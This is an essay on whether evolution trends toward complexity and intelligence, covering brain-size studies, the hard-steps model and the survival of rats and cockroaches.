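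Critics object that the amount of functional information depends on which function we choose, and that nobody can calculate it for a cell, because nobody can test every possible arrangement of a cell's parts. The claim that selection for a function improves the function may also seem close to a truism. A further problem is that the law could be true without complexity increasing in McShea's sense. In the RNA example, functional information doubles from 10 to 20 bits, but the molecule still has ten letters. Likewise, a tapeworm without a gut may be a rarer and better solution to living in an intestine than its ancestor was, in which case functional information rose while the number of organs fell.

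### When selection favours less

Animals often lose complexity as they evolve. Tapeworms have no gut and usually have about 400 nerve cells or fewer, whereas their free-living relatives have at least 8,000. Dicyemids, which are parasites of octopuses and their kin, are related to much more complex animals such as molluscs and flatworms, but can have fewer than 40 cells and no nerves. Free-living animals lose parts too. Clams and oysters have no heads, though their ancestors almost certainly did. These filter feeders and their relatives include about 9,200 living species, according to Czekanski‐Moir and Rundell, who think such losses are at least as frequent in animal evolution as gains. They may be right, but their evidence is a collection of striking cases. McShea objects to collecting examples of increase because an equal number of decreases may cancel them, and the same objection applies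 to collecting examples of decrease.

In *Fitness and Overfitness*, Rappeport and Nitzan (2025) describe the two usual explanations for the loss of complex parts. These parts take energy to build and maintain, and mutations gradually ruin any part that selection does not preserve. Both could help explain why many cave animals lost their sight.

Their own model suggests a third reason, which applies even if complexity has no direct disadvantage. Each organism in the model inherits a rule for turning cues from its surroundings into traits. A plant's rule might set its flowering date from the length of the day. A more complex rule has more adjustable settings and could also use last week's rain, the wind and the soil temperature. Such a rule can match this year's conditions almost perfectly by chance and then fail next year. In the simulations, the fittest individual in any one generation typically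 had one of the most complex rules, but it was a different individual each time. The rules that took over in the long run were usually about as complex as the environment required. Frequent changes in the environment favoured simpler rules.

In this model, selection favours the right amount of complexity rather than the greatest amount. It could still produce a rising trend if environments became more complex. The biologist C. H. Waddington suggested something like this in 1969, arguing that more species create more complex niches, which more complex organisms then fill. McShea found no solid evidence for this or any of the other standard reasons for expecting an increase. The model also starts with every level of complexity present and has no mutation, so it shows which organisms win but not how complex ones arise.

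Butterworth, Rogers and Wills (2026), in *Evolutionary path dependence of semantic complexity*, model how complexity arises in an animal with several pairs of legs, which must gather food, handle it and walk. Each pair divides a limited capacity among these tasks, and the animal's fitness depends only on the task it performs worst. At first all the pairs must be identical, so each is a mediocre generalist. Then a mutation lets the front pair evolve separately. If the front legs specialise in gathering food, the others can divide their capacity between walking and handling, and the animal reaches the highest possible fitness with just two kinds of leg.

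Selection may instead lead the rear legs to do the gathering and the front pair to do the rest. This is better than having identical legs, but only a local peak. The lineage cannot reach the best arrangement until further mutations let more legs evolve separately, and by then it has more kinds of leg than it needed. Selection increases complexity as long as extra complexity opens the way to higher fitness. Once a lineage has reached the highest fitness, complexity still tends to drift upward if it does little harm to fitness, because more of the equally fit bodies are complex than simple. In this model, an animal may have a more elaborate body simply because its ancestors specialised the wrong legs first.

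## Does evolution tend to produce intelligence?

Eyes that form images have evolved perhaps forty separate times, and the biologist Ernst Mayr concluded that evolving them is not at all improbable. This is an example of convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits without inheriting them from a shared ancestor. Simon Conway Morris has used convergence to make the best-known case that evolution has a direction. In his 2003 book *Life's Solution*, he argues that evolution repeatedly produces similar solutions to the problems that environments pose. On this view, as summarised by Watson (2025) in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, organisms like those on Earth, including something like us, are inevitable wherever life arises.

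The argument from convergence does not require selection to have a goal. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because water resists both in the same way, and perhaps learning is likewise useful to any animal that faces certain problems. But convergence shows only that lineages can reach a trait easily, not that they generally move toward it. Blindness, for example, is also convergent, since cave animals have independently lost their sight many times.

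The journalist Robert Wright (1999) gave a different reason to expect intelligence, in a *New Yorker* essay attacking Gould. Gould had argued that lineages should wander at random, because selection adapts organisms to local environments, which change more or less at random. Wright replied that an animal's environment consists largely of other living things. The bombardier beetle, for example, sprays attackers with a scalding mix of chemicals, and skunks and one species of mouse have since evolved behaviour that makes the beetle waste its spray before they eat it. This is an arms race, like the one between wolves and deer. Arms races can also occur between rivals within a species. Male chimpanzees form coalitions to gain power and mates. If the shrewder males father more young, males in the next generation have to be shrewder still to get ahead.

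Wright's fossil evidence comes from Jerison, who devised the EQ. In North America, carnivores and the herbivores they hunted both evolved larger brains relative to their body size over tens of millions of years. The relative brain size of comparable South American herbivores hardly changed. Wright says these herbivores faced no predators, but South America had some, including large flesh-eating birds, so the comparison is weaker than he suggests.

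Wright also treats complex behaviour as a small amount of intelligence. But the skunk's trick is innate, like a spider's web, so it is not evidence of intelligence. Arms races can just as well produce thicker shells, stronger poisons or faster legs. They explain how selection could keep favouring intelligence in some lineages, but not why it would in most.

### Clever animals on distant branches

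Crows count and use tools, ravens plan ahead, and cockatoos have learned to open booby-trapped rubbish bins. In Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), the neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün says that a bird with a 10-gram brain does pretty much the same as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram brain. Male bottlenose dolphins form alliances and alliances between alliances. Octopuses solve puzzles, unscrew jars and carry shells to use as shields.

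The last common ancestor of birds and mammals was a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago. If it already had the brain circuits that intelligence depends on, crows and chimpanzees owe their intelligence partly to shared ancestry. Neuroscientists have argued about this for decades. Mammals do much of their thinking with the neocortex, a sheet of six layers on the outside of the brain. Birds have clumps of neurons instead, though *Conscious birds* describes recent imaging that found layers and columns in their sensory areas. In the 1960s, Harvey Karten found that one of these clumps, the dorsal ventricular ridge, contains circuits much like those of the neocortex, and concluded that both groups had inherited them. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and found that the two structures grow from different regions, which suggested separate origins.

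Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 addressed the question again. Two followed neurons from the embryo to the adult brain, combining Karten's approach with Puelles's, and the third compared stretches of DNA that control genes in brain cells. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, by Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, compared chicks, mice and geckos. All three have a basic circuit in which an input neuron receives signals from the senses, a second neuron integrates them, and a third sends the result elsewhere. The researchers injected chick embryos with a chemical that marks newly formed neurons to find out when each part of the circuit forms. The input neurons form first in the chick's ridge, whereas other neurons form before them in the mouse. The neurons also come from different parts of the embryonic brain in the two animals,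 and the excitatory ones, which pass signals on, mature into different types. If birds and mammals had inherited a finished circuit, one would expect them to build it in much the same way.

The second study, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, also found that many excitatory neurons had diverged, though those in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, had not. It also found that neurons from different parts of a bird's embryonic brain can become alike as they mature. The third, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, found that the DNA switches controlling inhibitory neurons, which quieten other cells, are very similar in the two groups. Experts still disagree about who was right in the old argument. Maria Tosches, who studies brain development, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles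 was right, whereas Güntürkün thinks the results are closer to Karten's view.

These experiments support the view that the circuits evolved separately, partly from inherited components. They do not directly trace the origin of intelligence, because the researchers studied chickens and mice rather than crows and apes. But most birds and mammals lack the exceptional abilities of crows and apes, so those abilities must have evolved much later than the split between birds and mammals. *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative* dates the enlargement of brains in parrots, crows, whales and dolphins to about 20 million years before human brains enlarged. These cases are still not fully independent, because crows and parrots belong to closely related groups of birds, and apes and dolphins both started with a neocortex.

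The octopus is the clearest case of intelligence evolving separately from ours. According to Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, its last common ancestor with mammals was presumably a tiny, unintelligent marine worm. Octopus brains have almost nothing in common with ours except that both are made of neurons. Complex intelligence has therefore evolved at least twice from ancestors without it, and probably four or five times if we count large later increases separately.

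### Are brains getting bigger?

A few intelligent lineages could evolve whether or not there is a general trend toward intelligence. The Marsh–Lartet rule is the old idea that relative brain size rises throughout mammalian evolution. Researchers can now test it on more than a thousand species.

*Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* (Venditti, Baker and Barton, 2024) estimated how fast brain size relative to body size had changed on each branch of the family tree of 1,504 mammal species, then added up the change along the path from the root to each species. If most of the change was upward, the species that had changed most should have the largest brains for their bodies. They would not have larger brains, on average, if relative brain size had grown and shrunk equally often.

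The second pattern appeared only in primates, carnivores and rodents, and these three orders produced the entire rise across mammals. It was strongest in primates, whose brains grew on more than 80 per cent of the branches, while their bodies grew on fewer than 65 per cent. On the branch leading to humans, relative brain size changed 23 times as fast as the mammalian background rate. These look like driven trends, but they are local ones. Because rats are rodents, the result slightly weakens critics' use of the rat as an example of success without brains.

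The ratio of brain size to body size can also rise because bodies shrink. In *The evolution of mammalian brain size* (2021), Jeroen Smaers and colleagues studied about 1,400 living and extinct mammals, 107 of them known from fossils, and found that large relative brains evolved in very different ways. Elephants grew bigger bodies and, even more, bigger brains, according to the Max Planck Society's *Mammals evolved big brains after big disasters*. Dolphins generally became smaller while their brains grew. The California sea lion is remarkably intelligent but has a low relative brain size, because selection increased its body size. Most of the large changes followed either the mass extinction 66 million years ago or a period of climate change between 33 and 23 million years ago, which is not what one would expect if evolution pushed steadily toward intelligence.

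The two teams disagree about primates. Anjali Goswami, one of Smaers's co-authors, says in the Natural History Museum's *Evolving a bigger brain isn't always about intelligence* that primates kept the ancestral relation between brain and body size until quite late, with rapid shifts in some groups about 23 million years ago. Venditti and colleagues find a sustained increase over more than 55 million years. The disagreement may come partly from how the teams model brain size against body size. Smaers's team explained differences between groups by changes in the slope of a straight line on a logarithmic graph. Venditti's team found that a single curve fits better than a separate line for each order, because brain size increases more slowly with body size in large mammals than in small ones. In *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, Baker, Barton and Venditti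 (2025) have since found a curved relationship almost universally across 4,679 species from seven classes of animals.

The curve also affects older results. The EQ assumes a straight line, which predicts too large a brain for a very big mammal, so an elephant or a hippopotamus may have a larger brain for its size than its EQ suggests. With fossils, researchers must also estimate body size from a few bones. Most researchers had described two rapid jumps in the relative brain size of whales and dolphins. Waugh and Thewissen (2021), in *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans*, found that researchers had estimated body size differently for species from before and after the first jump, which had produced a spurious pattern.

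### The human line

The clearest increase in brain size is in the fossils of hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. The earliest hominins had brains of about 350 millilitres. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives a peak mean of 1,499 millilitres for *Homo sapiens* in the late Stone Age, a fourfold increase over some seven million years.

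How steadily the brain grew is less certain. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed 285 skulls, repeating the analysis a thousand times with different plausible dates, body weights and family trees. They found that relative brain size grew gradually within species, and faster in later species than in earlier ones. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* instead describes long periods with little change, and argues that the record is too uneven for growth to have been driven by change within species. A 2019 analysis, *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, favours a model with an accelerating upward trend, but this model fits only slightly better than one with acceleration and no built-in direction.

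Wright finds it incredible that a random walk produced such an increase in brain size, and he is probably right that selection played a large part. Püschel and colleagues suggest that the acceleration fits a feedback between larger brains and social life, technology or language. But hominins are one small group, studied so closely because they led to us. Their history is good evidence that selection can favour larger brains for a long time, but weak evidence that it usually does.

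Not every hominin followed the trend toward larger brains. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until tens of thousands of years ago, had a brain of only about 430 millilitres. It may descend from a larger-brained species that shrank on the island, or from an early hominin that already had a small brain.

### Brains that shrank

Bats probably lost brain tissue because they fly. Smaers's team found that the brains of small-brained mammals such as bats, marsupials and golden moles had shrunk disproportionately relative to their bodies. Dina Dechmann, a bat biologist on the team, points out that a brain takes a lot of energy to maintain and to carry in the air, and suggests that bats shed what they did not need. Venditti and colleagues add that relative brain size has changed about 2.5 times more slowly in bats than in mammals generally, perhaps because flight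 limits how much it can change. Marsupial mothers with larger litters have young with smaller brains, which Goswami attributes to each mother having to divide her energy among more offspring.

Some island mammals lost even more. *Myotragus*, an extinct goat-like animal from Majorca and Menorca, had a brain only about half the size expected for its body. Extinct dwarf hippos on Madagascar had brains up to 30 per cent smaller than that of an African hippo scaled down to the same weight. The usual explanation is that these islands had few or no large predators and little food to spare. An animal that put less energy into its brain and senses could survive there, but on the mainland predators might have killed it.

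Brains have also shrunk in domestic animals. A pig's brain is roughly a third smaller than that of a wild boar of equal weight. People feed pigs and protect them from wolves, so pigs can manage with less alertness than boars. Breeders also chose calmer animals, which may have reduced the parts of the brain involved in fear. Some of the difference may only reflect pigs' heavier bodies, since breeders wanted meat, and a smaller brain does not show that pigs are stupid. But all these cases fit the critics' premise that selection favours brain tissue only while its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

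### Would it happen again?

Gould thought that if the history of life were replayed from the beginning, human-like intelligence would almost certainly not appear again, because too much depended on accidents, such as which groups survived each mass extinction. He also thought that human brains grew large on the African savanna for a small number of reasons, and that most of what they do now is a by-product of the extra capacity. Natural selection could not have favored the ability to read, for example, because writing did not exist while brains were growing larger. If Gould is right, even strong selection for larger brains was not selection for science or technology.

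Wright answers that any particular lottery ticket is unlikely to win, but some ticket will. Similarly, the accidents of history may show that *Homo sapiens* was improbable without showing that an intelligent species was. This is a fair distinction, but by comparing evolution to a lottery, Wright assumes that some intelligent species would evolve, which is the point in dispute.

Mayr thought that eyes evolve easily but that high intelligence is extremely improbable. He estimated that new species had formed perhaps 50 billion times on Earth and that only one of these events had led to high intelligence. His count depends on a demanding standard of intelligence, which crows and octopuses do not meet. Even if the count is right, high intelligence could have been extremely unlikely in any one species and still likely to evolve somewhere on Earth. If each new species independently had one chance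 in 50 billion, the chance of it evolving in at least one of 50 billion species would be 1 − e^(−1), or about 63 per cent.

But if each species' chance were a hundred times lower, the planet's chance would be only about 1 per cent, and we would still count exactly one success, because with none, nobody would be here to count. This is the problem of observer selection. Whether technological species evolve on half of all suitable planets or on one in a billion, everyone who asks how often it happens lives on a planet where it did. Some philosophers think our existence still favours theories on which observers are common, but others dispute this.

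Convergence partly avoids this problem, because humans could have evolved whether or not octopuses became intelligent. The intelligence of octopuses and crows is therefore better evidence than our own that brains like theirs are not a fluke. But it is no evidence of how likely animals were to evolve in the first place, because octopuses, crows and humans all descend from the same early animals.

We have no second example of technological intelligence, but Mills and colleagues argue that its ingredients, including tool use, communication and learning from others, are all found in other animals. They also suggest that it may have evolved more than once among our relatives, with modern humans then taking over the niche. Researchers still debate whether our species drove the Neanderthals to extinction. Either way, Neanderthals shared almost all of our evolutionary history, so they are hardly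 an independent second example. Watson sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years, and takes the absence of one until recently as a sign that the final step was unlikely.

### The hard-steps model

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter built a model based on observer selection. He noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of 10 billion years. He reasoned that if intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, two unrelated processes would have the same timescale by coincidence, which seemed unlikely. The remaining possibility was that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts. In that case, most planets never produce observers, and the few that do must produce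 them within their star's lifetime, probably late in it.

Carter explained the long wait by one or more hard steps. In his later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), a step is hard if it is essential for intelligent observers and "against the odds within the allowed time". Suppose a planet stays habitable for a time T and needs n hard steps, one after another. Among the rare planets that complete all of them, the share that has finished by time t is

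(t/T)^n.

With four steps, only (1/2)^4, or one in sixteen, of these lucky planets finish in the first half of the available time. The steps tend to be evenly spaced, and on average the last one comes at

T × n/(n + 1).

Carter originally set T, the time available for observers to evolve, at 10 billion years. With one hard step, his model then predicts that observers appear after 5 billion years, close to the 4.5 billion they took on Earth. But the Sun is getting brighter and will probably make Earth uninhabitable long before it dies. If T is about 5.7 billion years, humans arrived when 80 per cent of the time had gone, and a model with four hard steps fits best.

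Later writers proposed many candidates. The most popular are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with a nucleus, animals, and humans. Mills and colleagues point out that these events each seem to have happened once, at intervals averaging 0.84 billion years, as the model predicts. They offer a different explanation for both the single occurrences and the spacing.

An evolutionary event may look unique because the other lineages in which it happened have died out. More than a billion years ago, an ancestor of plants took in a photosynthetic bacterium, which became the part of the cell that captures sunlight. An amoeba called *Paulinella* did something similar 90 to 140 million years ago, though biologists long thought this had happened only once. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, no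 one would recognise the event today. An event may also happen only once because the first lineage fills the niche so completely that no other can repeat it.

Humans may have appeared late in Earth's history because suitable conditions also came late. People cannot live permanently where there is less than about 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen. The air reached that level reliably only 420 to 400 million years ago, after about 91 per cent of Earth's history had passed. Mills and colleagues claim to have found a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, but not to have refuted it.

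Carter believed in hard steps mainly because he could think of nothing else that would have delayed us, and their alternative removes that reason. But it does not show that the steps were easy. The oxygen came from photosynthesis, so if photosynthesis was a lucky accident, suitable air was too. Oxygen also cannot explain why about 400 million years passed between the air becoming breathable and anyone building a fire.

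Watson accepts that the planet changes slowly and adds the delays to the model. If the steps are followed by waiting periods that total D, during which the next step cannot happen, the last step comes on average at

(nT + D)/(n + 1).

With D at 1.5 billion years, the best fit falls from four hard steps to two or three. Watson favours oxygen-producing photosynthesis, probably the complex cell, and the emergence of humans. He proposes testing whether this kind of photosynthesis is a hard step by looking for planets whose air contains both oxygen and gases such as methane, which oxygen would destroy unless living things kept replacing them. Astronomers should find almost none if the step is hard, so finding many would show that it is not. Even then we would not know how often photosynthesis leads to animals, or how often animals evolve intelligence like ours.

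### Three claims about intelligence

The claim that intelligence sometimes evolves needs no more support than a single octopus.

A stronger claim is that intelligence evolves repeatedly under certain conditions. The evidence supports repeated evolution, at least among animals that already have nervous systems, because flexible problem-solvers have evolved on widely separated branches of that group. The evidence about the conditions is weaker. Venditti and colleagues list social life, diet, longer maternal care and hands guided by sharp vision as possible reasons for the trend in primates, but say the trend is still unexplained. The evidence for repeated evolution does not extend to technological intelligence, which has appeared in only one small group.

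The evidence counts against the last claim, that selection as such aims at intelligence, and even against the weaker claim that it pushes most lineages that way without having an aim. Only three of the mammal orders that Venditti and colleagues tested show a trend toward larger relative brains, and selection has probably helped to shrink brains in bats and in animals on islands. Conway Morris and Wright could still be right that some intelligent species was likely to appear on Earth sooner or later. That would require selection to favor intelligence in only a few lineages out of millions.

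## What do cockroaches and rats show about survival?

People spend an estimated 500 million US dollars a year fighting rats (Richardson, McCoy and colleagues, 2025, *Increasing rat numbers in cities are linked to climate warming*), yet still share most of the world's cities with them. Critics of the idea that evolution follows an upward path cite rats and cockroaches as evidence that more intelligent species are not better at surviving. But "survival" here can mean either resilience or persistence, and an animal can have a lot of one without the other. Resilience is the capacity of a population or species to withstand a shock or recover from it. Persistence is how long a species or clade (an ancestor and all its descendants) lasts before it goes extinct.

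### How fast a population comes back

If a disaster leaves a fraction f of a population alive, the survivors must double log₂(1/f) times to restore the population to its former size. After a 90 per cent kill, f is 0.1, so recovery requires log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings. That number is the same for every species, but the time a doubling takes varies enormously.

In August 2011 conservationists dropped poison bait over Henderson Island in the South Pacific, killing all but 60 to 80 of its roughly 120,000 Pacific rats. Two years later the island had about 75,000. These rough figures, extrapolated from trap catches and genetic markers, imply that the population doubled about ten times, or once every 2.4 months. At that rate, rats would recover from a 90 per cent kill in about eight months.

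Other rats recover about as quickly. In New Zealand, *Assessing Two Different Aerial Toxin Treatments for the Management of Invasive Rats* reports that poison cut one population by 98 per cent, from about 26 rats per hectare to 0.5. Growth levelled off after 14 months, at less than half the old density. Black rats in Ugandan villages recovered from trapping in an average of two months, according to *Rodent control to fight Lassa fever*, so fast that rats from nearby probably moved in.

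Elephants breed far more slowly. *Slow intrinsic growth rate in forest elephants* (Turkalo, Wrege and Wittemyer, 2017) used 23 years of records on individual animals in the Central African Republic and found that forest elephants have a low capacity to reproduce. A breeding female has a calf once every five or six years, compared with three or four for savannah elephants, according to the Wildlife Conservation Society's *A Lost Century for Forest Elephants*. The researchers attribute the slow breeding to the forest, where most new leaves grow high in the canopy, out of reach.

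Newshub's *Elephants face century to recover from poaching* (2016) reports that poachers reduced the number of forest elephants by 65 per cent between 2002 and 2013. Researchers expect recovery to take 80 to 90 years, according to Science News' *As IUCN votes on ivory trade, elephants' future looks bleak*. Recovering from a 65 per cent loss takes about 1.5 doublings, so each doubling takes 53 to 59 years. Science News adds that savannah elephant populations double more than twice as fast. The table compares both kinds of elephant with rats, and with a human population growing at about 2 per cent a year, close to the fastest the world population has ever grown.

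| Population | Time to double | Time to recover from a 90 per cent loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific rats on Henderson Island | 2.4 months | 8 months |
| Savannah elephants | under 30 years | under 100 years |
| Humans | 35 years | about 115 years |
| Forest elephants | 53–59 years | 175–197 years |

These sums assume steady growth, whereas real populations slow down as they run short of food or space. They still show why rats are so hard to get rid of. After a 99.9 per cent kill, rats need only three times as many doublings to recover as after a 90 per cent kill, so they recover in two years instead of eight months. To eliminate a population, people have to kill every rat or leave too few to breed. That is possible, at least where no new rats can arrive. Conservationists have cleared introduced rodents from more than 580 islands.

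The clever animals in the table may recover slowly because of their size rather than their intelligence. In *African forest elephants are really slow breeders*, du Toit (2016) points out that the fastest rate at which a species' population can grow is related to its body mass. An elephant has a large brain but also weighs several tonnes, so comparing it with a rat cannot separate the effect of intelligence from the effect of size. Giant tortoises also breed slowly, taking 20 years or more to mature, and they are not known for being especially clever.

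Norway rats, the common brown rats of cities, can produce far more young than they need to keep their numbers steady. *A Two-Year Ecological Study of Norway Rats* estimates that a female in Salvador, Brazil, produces 79 young a year. At a forest elephant's birth rate, that many births would take about four centuries. Yet the number of rats in Salvador did not differ significantly between seasons, so most of the young must die or leave. The high birth rate increases the population only when something, such as a poisoning campaign, leaves food and nesting places unused.

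### Tough bodies and evolving populations

Cockroaches also breed quickly. In *Cockroaches*, the entomologist Coby Schal (2011) says that a female German cockroach, the small brown species common in kitchens, produces about 320 young in her lifetime, from eight egg cases of 40 eggs each. Schal says this is not unusually high for an insect. But if only one in sixteen of the young survived to breed, each pair would leave 20 offspring, and the population would grow tenfold in a generation. That would undo a 90 per cent kill in a few months.

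Individual cockroaches are also hardy. They eat almost anything people eat, as well as soap and glue, and they hide in cracks a few millimetres wide. Most small species can live up to several weeks without food and a week without water. A German cockroach can live for a week without its head because it breathes through holes along its body, its blood clots quickly, and clusters of nerve cells in its thorax and abdomen control much of what it does.

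Poison kills cockroaches well at first but often stops working. German cockroaches had evolved resistance to 42 insecticide ingredients by 2016, according to *Transcriptome Responses to Defined Insecticide Selection Pressures in the German Cockroach*. Fardisi, Gondhalekar and colleagues observed this in apartments in Indianapolis and in Danville, Illinois, and reported it in *Rapid evolutionary responses to insecticide resistance management interventions by the German cockroach* (2019). For six months, they treated some apartments with a single bait containing the insecticide abamectin, some with three products in rotation, and some with a spray that mixed two other insecticides. They replaced the spray with a bait after four months because it was failing.

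Only the single bait in Indianapolis brought cockroach numbers close to zero. Before the trial, the team had tested cockroaches from both places with a dose of abamectin strong enough to kill 99 per cent of a susceptible laboratory strain. None of the Indianapolis cockroaches survived it, but 16 per cent of those from Danville did, and in Danville the bait failed. The team then bred from cockroaches that had survived the treatments in Indianapolis, and between 50 and 71 per cent of the offspring survived the same dose. Cockroaches from apartments treated only with abamectin had also become more resistant to the insecticides in the spray.

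The team could not leave any apartments untreated for comparison, but a rise from zero to more than half within months is hard to explain without selection. The same kind of evolutionary rescue lets a few resistant bacteria restore a population after an antibiotic, and it doesn't require any cockroach to learn anything. Some populations have also evolved a distaste for glucose, which manufacturers had used to sweeten poisoned bait. Their ancestors survived because they happened to dislike glucose and so didn't eat the bait that killed the others.

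### Would cockroaches survive a nuclear war?

The best-known claim about cockroaches is that they would inherit the Earth after a nuclear war. Iowa State University Extension's *Cockroaches and "The Bomb"* (1996) puts the lethal radiation dose at 67,500 rems for the American cockroach, 90,000 to 105,000 for the German cockroach, and 800 or more for a person. On these figures, cockroaches can withstand roughly 80 to 130 times as much radiation as people can.

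Other experiments found much less tolerance, partly because they measured different kinds of harm. India Environment Portal's *Myth of cockroachs immunity to nuclear irradiation busted* cites a 1963 study in which 6,400 rads killed 93 per cent of immature German cockroaches, and a 1957 study in which 1,000 rads interfered with fertility. (For gamma rays, a rad and a rem are about the same.) An adult that survives but cannot breed does not help its species survive, so the fertility figure may matter most. That dose is not far above the one that kills a person.

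Cockroaches resist radiation poorly compared with other insects. Schal describes a 1975 experiment in which 15,000 rads of gamma radiation shortened the life expectancy of six species of moth by 7 to 33 per cent, but that of six species of cockroach by about 90 per cent. The American cockroach, famous for being hardy, did worst. Adult fruit flies (*Drosophila melanogaster*) are about 300 times as resistant to radiation as humans, according to Trinca and de Navascués (2025).

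Biologists usually say adult insects resist radiation because most of their cells have stopped dividing, and radiation does the most damage to dividing cells. But Trinca and de Navascués point out that fruit fly larvae, whose cells divide rapidly, are even more resistant than adults. They think insects are resistant mainly because their bodies and genomes are small. A fruit fly has about a thirty-sixth as much DNA as a person, so radiation is less likely to hit its DNA. If they are right, a cockroach's tolerance for radiation is mostly a side effect of being a small insect, and is weak evidence of how well selection has prepared it for disasters.

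Cold would be a danger as well as radiation. German cockroaches cope badly with cold and live in heated buildings. If a war cut off the heating, those in cold countries would probably die during the winter.

### A young species in an old group

Cockroaches are also known for being ancient. *De Novo Transcriptome of the Hemimetabolous German Cockroach (Blattella germanica)* describes their bodies as "virtually unchanged" for about 350 million years. That figure refers to the cockroach body form rather than a single species, so comparing it with the 300,000 years or so that *Homo sapiens* has existed does not show that cockroaches are a thousand times better at lasting.

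The German cockroach is a young species. In *Solving the 250-year-old mystery of the origin and global spread*, Tang, Vargo and colleagues (2024) compared DNA from 281 German cockroaches from 17 countries. They concluded that the species evolved from the Asian cockroach, which still lives outdoors, about 2,100 years ago, probably in India or Myanmar. The two species differ by only nine of the 1,536 DNA letters in one gene, while other members of the same genus differ from them by more than 80.

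The German cockroach's spread follows human history. Tang and colleagues estimate that German cockroaches moved west to the Middle East about 1,200 years ago, probably with the traders and armies of the Islamic caliphates, and east about 390 years ago with European colonial trade. They reached Europe about 270 years ago, shortly before the first written records of them. Steamships shortened their journeys, and heated houses let them settle in places otherwise too cold for them. These dates are estimates from models of how the populations split, but the small genetic differences between German cockroaches around the world also suggest a recent spread.

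Comparing 350 million years with 300,000 years means comparing a whole group of insects with a single species, humans. Our species is more than a hundred times as old as the German cockroach, and vertebrates as a group have existed for over 500 million years, longer than cockroaches. As Czekanski‐Moir and Rundell point out, the arthropod and vertebrate lineages have also had the same amount of time to evolve since they split.

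A large group can last a very long time even if its species are fragile. Suppose a catastrophe gives each species a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If each species' fate were independent of the others, a group of 4,500 species, about as many as Schal counts among cockroaches, would disappear with probability 0.99^4500, or about 2 in 10^20. Real catastrophes often kill related species together, so this calculation exaggerates the safety of large groups. Even so, the age of a group is poor evidence that any one species in it is hard to eliminate.

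"Virtually unchanged" is misleading too. Many of the oldest fossils called cockroaches have long egg-laying tubes, which modern cockroaches lack, and they may be as closely related to mantises as to modern cockroaches. Termites also evolved from cockroaches, as *Cockroaches as Vectors of Pathogens and Antimicrobial Resistance* explains. A clade that includes every cockroach must therefore include termites, some of which live in colonies of millions and build mounds taller than a person.

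Not all rat species are good at surviving. Maclear's rat was once abundant on Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean, but it died out within a few years after black rats arrived by ship around 1900, possibly from a disease they carried.

### Living off people

Only about 30 of the roughly 4,500 known cockroach species live closely with people, according to *Cockroaches as Vectors of Pathogens and Antimicrobial Resistance*. Schal describes others that live in deserts, caves, rotting logs, pools of water inside tropical plants, and the Siberian steppe, where winter temperatures can fall to −40°C. Biologists have never found the German cockroach, a household species, established in any natural habitat, so it might well die out soon if people disappeared.

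Rats also owe much of their range to people. Like the German cockroach, the black rat began its worldwide spread in India (Baig, Farah and colleagues, 2022, *Genomic Analysis Reveals Subdivision of Black Rats (Rattus rattus) in India*). The Norway rat travelled out of Asia along human trade routes and now lives on every populated continent, according to *Demographic drivers of Norway rat populations from urban slums in Brazil*.

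Richardson and colleagues studied whether rat populations in cities are still growing. Cities rarely count their rats, so the team used public complaints and inspection records from 16 cities, mostly in North America, covering an average of 12 years per city. The numbers rose in eleven cities, including Washington, New York and Amsterdam. They fell in Tokyo, Louisville and New Orleans, and showed no clear trend in Dallas and St Louis.

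Rats increased most in cities that had warmed most, had less vegetation, or had denser human populations. Warmer weather may give rats more time to forage and breed, and more people leave more food waste. With only 16 cities, it is difficult to tell these causes apart. The researchers also tracked rats through complaints, which might rise for reasons unrelated to rats. They tried to limit that problem by choosing cities whose reporting systems had stayed largely the same, and earlier studies had found that complaints match trapping results fairly well.

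Rodents in general are not doing as well as city rats. Wan, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained population decline of rodents is linked to accelerated climate warming*, examined decades of records for 115 rodent populations in China and found that 54 were declining. Warming and human activity therefore do not benefit rodents in general, but city rats benefit because they can use what cities offer.

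### What rats and cockroaches can learn

Rats are a poor example for the critics, who need a species that succeeds without intelligence. Rats are good at learning, which is largely why psychologists have studied how they learn for more than a century. They learn well even though their brains are small for their bodies. A 300-gram rat with a 2-gram brain has an EQ (brain size relative to that expected for the body) of about 0.4, hardly more than a hippopotamus's.

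In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let hungry rats wander through a maze for ten days with no food at the end. On the eleventh day the researchers added food. By the next day, the rats made about as few mistakes as rats that had found food there from the start, so they must have learned the layout before they had any use for it. In a later experiment, rats worked out without training how to open a door and free a trapped companion.

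Learning also helps rats avoid being killed. Wild rats are wary of new objects, so researchers often leave traps unset for several days until the rats get used to them. A rat usually tries only a little of an unfamiliar food, and if it feels ill hours later, it avoids that food from then on. Pest controllers therefore rely on poisons that take days to work, because a rat that falls ill days after a meal is unlikely to connect the illness with the meal. Rats also learn to prefer foods they smell on one another's breath.

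It is harder to say how much rats' success depends on intelligence. The poison on Henderson Island acted slowly, so learning probably did little to protect the rats there. The few survivors restored the population by breeding, and a less intelligent animal with the same birth rate might have recovered just as fast. A rat that learns quickly has more chances to benefit in a city where people keep changing their traps and baits.

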